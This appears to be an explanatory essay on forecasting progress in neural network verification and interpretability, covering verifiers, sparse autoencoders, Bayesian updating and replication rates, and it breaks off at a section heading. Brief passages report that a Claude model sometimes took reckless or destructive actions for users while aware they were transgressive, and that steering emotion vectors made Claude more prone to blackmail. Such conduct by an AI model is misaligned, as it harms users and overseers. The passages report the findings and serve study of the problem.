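# Forecasting progress in neural network verification and interpretability from announced milestones

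## What verification and interpretability claims say

Neural network verification and interpretability both study trained neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Verification researchers try to prove that a network's output always has a stated property, while interpretability researchers try to explain how the network arrives at its output. A neural network is a mathematical function with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only the training procedure, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

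Safety researchers care about verification and interpretability because ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Companies and universities regularly announce advances in both fields. A milestone claim is a public statement that a safety technique has reached a stated level of performance or understanding, for example that a verifier can now handle networks of a certain size. Most milestone claims are based on a narrow claim, which is what the experiment showed for the models and data it used. The broad claim is the wider conclusion that readers, and sometimes the authors, draw from it.

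### Neural network verification

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. If a network labels one of these pictures "cat", the verification task is to prove that the label stays the same however the picture is altered, as long as no colour value moves by more than 8 steps. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, and a viewer would hardly notice a change that small.

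Testing cannot settle the matter. There are up to 17^3072 permitted pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. A proof has to cover them all at once, and a toy network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use as a running example shows how that is possible. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and applies the function σ, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero (engineers call it ReLU):

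z₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂)
z₃ = σ(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = σ(−z₁ + 2z₂)
y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Suppose the network picks label 1 unless y₂ exceeds y₁. No input can make it pick label 2, because z₃ and z₄ are both outputs of σ and so are never negative, which means y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero. Larger networks seldom allow such a short proof. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof by calculation, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that verifiers designed to give an exact answer can need time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

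In general form, a property consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and the verifier must show that

for all x: if x satisfies the precondition, then f(x) satisfies the postcondition,

where f is the network. For the cat picture, the precondition is "within 8/255 of this photograph" and the postcondition is "the label is cat". Other properties fit the same mould. The field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, includes networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions and networks that predict flows in a power grid.

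A verifier can report a proof, produce a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or stop without a verdict. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict.

Repeating this over many pictures gives certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that no change up to a stated size can make the classifier mislabel them. One CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition labels 57.19% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For changes of up to 8/255, a verifier certified 35.49% of the pictures and ran out of time on 1.34%. For the rest of the correctly labeled pictures, about a fifth of the full test set, some permitted change makes the network mislabel them.

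Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when someone searches for small changes that fool it. It is a weaker measure than verified accuracy because a failed search does not prove that no such change exists, and the two numbers can be very far apart. Melis and colleagues trained a network to withstand attack, and its robust accuracy was 41.99% at a perturbation size of 8/255 against a standard set of automated attacks. Their verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, could not certify any of the first ten images they tried.

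In AI policy, "verification" can also mean inspecting whether a state or a company is keeping to a treaty or other agreement, which is unrelated to proofs about networks. Software verification is more closely related, but people write ordinary software line by line and can often specify what it should do, whereas nobody can define a cat in pixel values. The robustness property therefore requires only that the label stay the same for images close to one photograph whose correct label is already known, and it doesn't cover the next photograph. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that networks, which are learned from data, differ greatly from the step-by-step models that underlie software verification methods.

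### Interpretability

Most milestone claims use the field's own vocabulary. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Many interesting results don't meet this demanding standard.

A neuron is the basic unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the results, and passes on one number, called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature, which matters when an announcement reports millions of them.

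A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the small language model GPT-2 has to complete the second year plausibly when given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced how particular neurons in the model work together to make numbers below 11 less likely and higher ones more likely.

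Early researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. On this view, each feature is a pattern spread across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

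If superposition is right, someone has to pull the patterns apart again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this: it splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In a common version, the autoencoder turns a list of activations a into a much longer list of non-negative feature strengths s, then rebuilds an approximation â from s. Training minimises

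‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of s),

so the first term rewards a faithful copy and the second rewards using few features, with λ setting the balance. The copy is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features whose copy, put in place of GPT-4's own activity, made the model perform like one trained with a tenth of the computation. Nor has everyone given up on neurons: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do.

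To build a probe, researchers choose a concept in advance, such as whether a sentence is true, and train a simple classifier to detect it from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

### Four things people call progress

The word "progress" covers at least four kinds of event in these fields, and a forecaster who runs them together will go wrong quickly.

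One kind of milestone is a new method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "replacement model", which replaces the blocks of a language model that hold its neurons with an easier-to-read component trained to imitate them. The team then graphed how the features in this component influence one another on a given prompt, and supported the method with graphs of simple behaviours in an 18-layer model. A result like this establishes that a kind of analysis is possible. Researchers still have to measure how often it works and how closely the replacement resembles the original.

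A better benchmark score is easier to state and easier to overrate. Melis and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 35.52% to 35.84%, or about 32 more pictures in 10,000. When they reran the comparison using the same teacher network and training pipeline for every method, their method scored 35.60% and the previous record holder 34.55%. The ranking held, but the change of set-up alone lowered their score by 0.24 points, three quarters of the announced gain, so the second decimal deserves little weight. A network of a different design had already reached 40.39%.

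Another kind of claim is that a result has been replicated, meaning that other people repeated the study and got the same result. Anthropic researchers reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains "emotion vectors", patterns of activity that correspond to 171 emotion concepts, and that the main axis of variation among them correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) looked for the same structure in two open models, using a method rebuilt from the published description because Anthropic had not released its code. The best correlations for pleasantness were 0.76 and 0.83, though these are the highest values over some thirty to forty layers per model. A second axis, for how agitated an emotion is, was weaker, with a best correlation of 0.45 compared with the original 0.66.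 The paper did not test the finding that matters most for safety, that strengthening emotion vectors made Claude more prone to misbehaviour such as blackmail. A forecaster can therefore count the pleasantness axis as replicated, but has no new evidence for the causal claim.

Replications vary in how independent and how exact they are. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, published replications and extensions of circuit tracing. Lindsey and Ameisen also co-wrote the original paper, so the group's work is partly a retest, meaning a new and usually harder test of a published result, by its authors or by others. The interpretability company Goodfire ran its own check on the war-years task. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports readable, relevant features but some differences from the circuit that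 Hanna and colleagues had found. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports only a qualitative match to Anthropic's sparse autoencoder results, on an open model and without the resources for an exhaustive check.

The last kind of progress is use in a real safety decision. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic drew on interpretability for its alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as intended. The company reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. In the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still described experimenting with such methods as practical tools. Using interpretability in an assessment does not mean that it changed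 the decision, however. Anthropic did keep one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, but the reason it gave was the model's large increase in capabilities.

### Where claims appear and who has checked them

A single result may appear as a blog post, then as a preprint, and a year later as a conference paper. Different people will have looked at each version.

Blog posts and research notes can be published without anyone outside the author's organisation having read them. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers of its informal notes, *Circuits Updates* (2026), to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting. In the June 2026 issue, three researchers tried averaging a model's activity over a whole conversational turn before applying a sparse autoencoder. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a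 description of the turn 77% of the time. But the same judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, against 95% with ordinary features. The team's request is sensible because a headline could truthfully report either comparison alone, and both come from an experiment on one layer of one mid-sized model.

Company papers are longer and more careful, and colleagues have usually criticised the drafts. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, was published on a site that Anthropic runs, so no outside editor could reject it. System cards also belong here, as an organisation's own reports of how its safety work performed. Outsiders often cannot repeat the work because the company keeps the model, the code or both private.

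A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server, where moderators check that it is on topic and looks like scholarship but not that it is correct. Authors can also revise a preprint. Arora and colleagues posted theirs in January 2026 and a revised version by June, so a forecaster should note which version a news story describes.

In peer review, a conference or journal sends a paper to a few specialists, typically three or four at the large machine-learning conferences. They look for errors of reasoning, missing comparisons and overstated conclusions, and they can reject the paper, but they rarely rerun the experiments. The emotion-vector replication appeared at a conference workshop, where review is lighter.

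Competition results get a check that the other forms of claim lack, because someone other than the authors runs the program. In VNN-COMP the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each task. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up scores zero, so guessing is a poor strategy. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers feed that input to the network to check whether it breaks the property. They cannot check a reported proof as directly, so it stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample or the benchmark's designers planted one. Ladner and colleagues name proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal. A competition also tests only the networks and properties on its list.

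### What a forecast is

A forecast that anyone can check later has a probability, a date and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. An example is "There is a 20% chance that by 31 December 2027 a published paper reports a ReLU network with at least 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255." "Verification is advancing fast" lacks all three elements. If the example left out "ReLU", the event would already have happened, because the 40.39% network mentioned above would count. A careful question-writer would also specify whether a preprint counts as published, and what happens if the verifier later turns out to be unsound.

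Once the date has passed, a scoring rule compares the probability with the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If no such network appears by the end of 2027, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If one does, it scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, so its values are twice as large, and some older studies still use it.)

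Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the true probability. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q, so making a forecast more cautious or more dramatic than q worsens the expected score. Luck still dominates the score on any single question. A 20% forecast can be sound even if the event happens, as long as events given 20% happen about one time in five over a long run. A question like "Will researchers understand language models by 2030?" cannot enter the average until someone specifies what would count as understanding.

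## How far an announcement should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a laboratory's new tool can explain most of what a language model does, and the laboratory then announces that the tool works. How far the forecast should rise depends on how likely the laboratory would have been to make the same announcement if the tool did not work. The forecaster can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

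### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. With odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of announcing success if its tool works and a 30% chance if it doesn't, perhaps because early results misled the team. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A forecast of 25% that the tool works is equivalent to odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 1 to 1, so the announcement raises the forecast to 50%.

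If the laboratory is under pressure to show progress and would announce with probability 80% even if the tool fails, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the forecast moves only from 25% to 27%. An announcement provides very little evidence if the organisation would probably make it either way, and confident wording does not help if the organisation would use the same wording in both cases.

The absence of an expected announcement is also evidence. In the first example, if the expected date passes without an announcement, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 1 to 7, and the forecast should drop below 5%. Forecasters easily miss this update because nothing prompts it. If they raise a forecast at every announcement but never lower it when one fails to appear, the forecast will drift too high.

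Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but it helps to know whether the organisation named its test before running it and whether it has ever published a failure. Released code and model weights should raise the ratio, because a team that doubts its own result has more to lose by letting outsiders check it.

A forecaster can multiply several ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new, given the others. Five news stories about one blog post are one piece of evidence. Counting each story as a separate factor of 3 would wrongly raise odds of 1 to 3 up to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

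### From the narrow claim to the forecast question

Forecast questions seldom ask whether an experiment came out as described. They ask about something further along, such as whether the method works on the models people use, or whether it passes a stated test by a stated date. The chance of getting there is a product:

P(all three) = P(it replicates) × P(it extends to other models, if it replicates) × P(it meets the forecast's test, if it does both)

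Multiplying values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 gives 0.06, or 6%. None of the three looks especially low, so people who estimate the probability of the broad claim in a single step tend to give a much higher number.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The 0.4 is the chance that the result extends to other models if it has already replicated. If a result that fails to replicate never extends, the overall chance of extension is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A forecaster who uses 0.2 as the second factor counts the risk of non-replication twice and gets 3% instead of 6%. Results that replicate are also better than average, so the later factors should often be higher than they seemed at the outset. A forecaster can also push any forecast down by adding steps, since seven steps at 0.7 each give 8%.

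The 6% covers only one route to the event. If unrelated work has an independent 10% chance of meeting the same test, the forecast should be 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%.

For interpretability, the second factor is the hardest to estimate. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no coherent account of when a finding about one model should hold for another, or even of what makes two circuits the same. Two circuits might count as the same because they do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth or connect to other parts in the same way. Trott tested a very simple mechanism, attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that look back at the preceding word or word fragment. The test covered nine training runs with different random starting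 points at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at about the same time in nearly all runs, after some 1,000 training steps, but their position in the model varied considerably, especially between sizes. Whether the finding "extends to other models" therefore depends on the criterion used in the forecasting question. The test was also mild, because all the models belonged to one family and were trained on the same data.

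### What share of positive findings is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to whole fields of research. Let R be the number of true relationships for every false one among those that researchers test. Let 1 − β be the power of a study, the probability that it detects a relationship that exists, and let α be the probability that it reports one that does not. The share of positive findings that are true is then

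(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is Bayes' rule again, with R as the prior odds and power divided by α as the likelihood ratio. If one tested idea in five is true, R is 0.25. With power of 0.5 and α at the usual 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds then become 2.5 to 1, so about 71% of positive findings are true.

Ioannidis then added a bias term, u. It stands for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance by trying several analyses and presenting the one that worked. The formula becomes

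([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

With u = 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the probability that a positive report is true is 0.1625/0.4975, or about 33%. The chance that a false idea produces a positive report rises from 5% to 33.5%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 1.9. Bias therefore brings the field closer to the laboratory that announces either way.

Statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to this term in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect, but called the proof partly circular, because the model weakens every study so much that hardly any could be convincing. The numbers above partly support their objection, since even a perfect study, with power of 1 and α of 0, cannot raise the share above R/(R + u), which is 45% here. Ioannidis (2007),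 in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the best study designs in the original paper reach 85%, and that even without bias the share probably stays below half for most research that is neither randomised nor large. The formula still holds, but its result depends heavily on u, which no one can observe directly. The practical way to estimate u is to repeat studies.

Announced successes are also less reliable in crowded fields. If ten teams test the same idea and a forecaster hears only that at least one succeeded, Ioannidis's formula for several teams puts the share of true findings at 38%, using the values above and assuming no bias.

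Few papers on verification or interpretability rely on a significance threshold, so it would be a mistake to apply these formulas to them mechanically. For a proof by a sound verifier, α is close to zero for the narrow claim. Interpretability researchers have more discretion because they choose the prompts, the layer, the metric and the examples to display, and each choice can raise u.

### Why the most impressive results shrink

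A measured effect is the true effect plus some error, so picking the largest measurements partly means picking the luckiest errors. Suppose ten teams each have a method that truly improves a score by 2 points, and each measures the gain with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 point. The best of the ten will report a gain of about 3.5 points on average, and that team is the most likely to issue a press release. When someone repeats the work, the expected gain is 2 points. The drop doesn't mean that anyone cheated or that the method fails. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and it also occurs when a single team tries ten versions and publishes the best one.

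Ioannidis also argues that in fields with few true effects to find, a very large reported effect may mainly reflect how strong the bias is. Whatever the cause, a forecaster should expect the gain to be smaller than announced when the work is repeated, especially if the announced gain is about as large as the noise.

### What happened when others repeated the work

Psychology has the best-known replication record. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Its 270 contributors used the original materials where possible, asked the original authors to comment on the plans, and publicly registered those plans before starting. The replications found an effect for 35 (36%) of the 97 studies that had originally reported one. The average effect, measured as a correlation,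 fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the characteristics of the teams did, which is relevant when an announcement comes from a famous laboratory.

The most prestigious journals did somewhat better. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times the original size. Thirteen (62%) replicated, and effects averaged half their original size. The team estimated that even the true effects were only 71% as large as first reported, so false positives explain only part of the shrinkage.

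The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, using new data or existing data that the original authors had not used. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern, 49% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The team also scored the replications by twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. A forecast question about whether a finding "will replicate" therefore means little unless it names a criterion.

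Rates outside social science vary even more. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently. Early geneticists searched a huge number of variants for a few real links, so R was tiny. At the other end, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 effort by Raff that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

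Researchers can often tell in advance which findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists 100 dollars each to bet on studies from the Open Science Collaboration's project. Each contract paid one dollar if the study replicated, so its price could serve as a probability. The markets correctly predicted 29 of 41 outcomes (71%), against 58% for a survey of the same people. This was a modest improvement on the 61% they would have scored by predicting failure every time. The traders were also too optimistic, with an average price of 55% when only 39% of the studies replicated. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* gives pooled accuracy figures for four such projects, 73% for markets and 66% for surveys. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters reached 76% and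 78% on their best measures, while none of three automated methods performed consistently well.

Dreber and colleagues also used the market prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true. The median was 8.8% before the original study and 56% after it. A successful replication raised it to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6.3%. The original study therefore multiplied the odds by about 13 but still left the hypothesis only slightly more likely to be true than false. The 56% is probably too high, since the traders were too optimistic.

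### What peer review detects

Acceptance at a major conference is limited evidence for a forecaster, because it depends partly on which committee reviews the paper. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested this by sending a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014 had found nearly the same share.

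The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that it rejected. But the committees were judging interest and novelty as well as correctness. They were least consistent in awarding the distinctions that journalists like to quote. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

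The evidence suggests that peer review is worse at catching errors than at being consistent. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers that had passed review at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and at the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how a reader should interpret the results. The team checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 83% of them. The checker also found only 60% of 90 errors that the team had planted, so the totals may well be too low. In an older and narrower audit, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) also found demonstrable statistical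 or arithmetical errors in 22 of 49 papers on predicting software defects.

These audits count only the errors that reviewers missed. Medical journals have measured detection directly by planting errors in manuscripts, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two such trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. Machine-learning reviewers, who also rarely rerun experiments, may do better or worse.

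AI reviewers have already beaten those human scores, though on different papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This gap matters for judging milestone claims because leaving a failed run out of a report is also an omission.

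Published mistakes also tend to go uncorrected. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) points out that these conferences have no official process for correcting an accepted paper. A forecaster who has already read a preprint should therefore raise the odds only a little when a conference accepts it. The absence of a published refutation is also weak evidence that nobody has found a problem.

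### Is psychology the wrong comparison?

A machine-learning researcher could fairly object that most of these base rates come from psychology, which studies small samples of people who differ from one another and from year to year. A neural network is stored as a file, so anyone who has the file and the code can rerun an experiment in an afternoon, on thousands of inputs, and get practically the same number.

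The Center for Open Science (2026), in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, reports that SCORE researchers reproduced 91% of social-science results at least approximately when they had both the data and the code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In machine learning, Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent AI models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, a test in which they must rerun the released code of papers already known to be reproducible.

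The objection is weaker when researchers withhold materials. Salunkhe and colleagues examined 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 33% came with code, data and trained weights. Another 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code. The team then asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. The highest success rate for any agent was 41% on papers that had released everything, 27% on those without weights and, for a different agent, 15% on those without code. These rates don't show how many of the results can be replicated, because many failures were the agents' own. The agents used on average 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts, and often wrote out a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper. None of them ran on a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Still, the drop from 41% to 15% gives an idea of how much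 harder checking becomes when materials are missing, and outsiders often have neither weights nor code for companies' private models.

Even when everything is public, rerunning the code does not test whether the interpretation is right, because it repeats any mistake in the program. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this point on their Princeton project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and have collected many examples. Most involve data leakage, in which information a model should not have at test time gets into its training or inputs, so it scores better than it would on new cases. An example is a model that predicts high blood pressure from data that include whether the patient takes drugs for it.

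Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, though it collects known problems and so doesn't show how common leakage is. They also examined civil war prediction, where complex models seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, and a faithful rerun would have reproduced the inflated scores.

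The survey covers scientists who use machine learning as a tool and deliberately leaves out research on machine-learning methods, but the same mechanism applies to interpretability. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a sentence is true, and the test sentences are near-copies of the training sentences. The probe will score well on every rerun, but the score will provide little evidence about whether the model represents truth.

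*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an AI system that evaluates interpretability studies by running their code as well as reading their reports. Three reruns of one study, which an AI agent had produced, found overlapping circuits, but the main measure of the circuits' quality was 0.72 each time instead of the reported 0.66. The evaluators also considered another failing of such agent-written studies, conclusions without enough justification, which rerunning the code would not fix. Human researchers may make these errors less often.

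SCORE gives a rough idea of how far being able to recompute a result falls short of being able to trust it. The success rate was 91% for rerunning shared data and code, but 49% for testing the same question on new data. A third part of the programme gave the data from 100 papers to at least five independent analysts each, who chose their own methods. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their analyses closely matched the original effect. The three parts used different sets of papers, so the differences between their results are only a rough guide.

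The objection therefore applies only to one factor in the product, the chance of replication. For a result on a public model with public code, 0.5 is too low, and 0.9 may be fair. The earlier forecast then rises from 6% to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11%. Even certain replication would raise it only to 12%, because the remaining doubt concerns other models and the forecast's own test. Claims that a network withstands attack have often failed under a stronger attack, even though anyone could reproduce the model's published score.

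## How fast neural network verification has advanced

A sound proof covers every attack within its stated limits, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate it as it can a test score. Such a proof takes a lot of computing time and memory, so progress in verification mostly means proving the same kinds of property about larger or more complicated networks, or proving them faster.

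### How a verifier works

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLU units, which are neurons that apply the function σ from the toy network above. The graph of σ is two straight lines that meet at zero. If a verifier can show that a neuron's input is never negative, it can replace the neuron with its input, and if the input is never positive, it can replace the neuron with zero. Verification is difficult because of unstable neurons, whose input may have either sign.

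The first two neurons of the toy network are enough to show the method. Add their outputs together:

z₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂), y = z₁ + z₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum of y is 2, but the verifier isn't given that value.

Interval bound propagation, the technique that takes the least compute, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both z₁ and z₂ being 2 at once. That can't happen, since z₁ is 2 only when x₂ is 1 and z₂ is 2 only when x₂ is −1.

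Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with a formula in the original inputs. If an unstable neuron's input t lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

σ(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. With l = −2 and u = 2, it gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This improves the bound from 4 to 3, but verification requires 2.5.

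The verifier now splits the problem into cases. If the first neuron is off, then z₁ = 0 and y = z₂, which is at most 2. If the first neuron is on, then z₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the line for z₂ still allows y to reach 3, so the verifier splits this case again. With the second neuron off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. With both on, y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. Since y stays below 2.5 in every case, the proof is complete.

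Researchers call this combination of bounds and cases branch and bound. The two unstable neurons could have required four cases, but three were enough because the first case needed no further split. A network with k unstable neurons can require up to 2^k cases. With 300 unstable neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90, so a verifier succeeds only if its bounds are tight enough to close most branches early.

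Much of the field's progress has come from tightening the bounds and processing the cases faster. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the sequence of methods combined in the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. The first, CROWN, supplied the linear bounds. Many slopes are valid for the line below an unstable neuron's graph, so α-CROWN adjusts the slope for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as possible. β-CROWN builds the case distinctions into the same calculation, so that a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at once.

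### What the NP-completeness result means

In 2017 *Reluplex*, by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". The question "does this network have a counterexample?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Katz and colleagues showed this by translating 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete, into questions about networks. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no method can answer every such question in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

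The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a particular network is hard to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of these translated puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. Developers can also train a network so that few of its neurons are unstable, or accept a fast verifier that sometimes gives no verdict.

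A network's size alone also doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark on the stability of a drone controller whose network has 275 parameters (adjustable numbers). Only two of the 13 tools proved any of its properties within the limit of about half a minute per task. On another benchmark, with traffic-sign classifiers of 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any property, although the best found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks. A forecast about "networks of a billion parameters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of network and the property to be verified.

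### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

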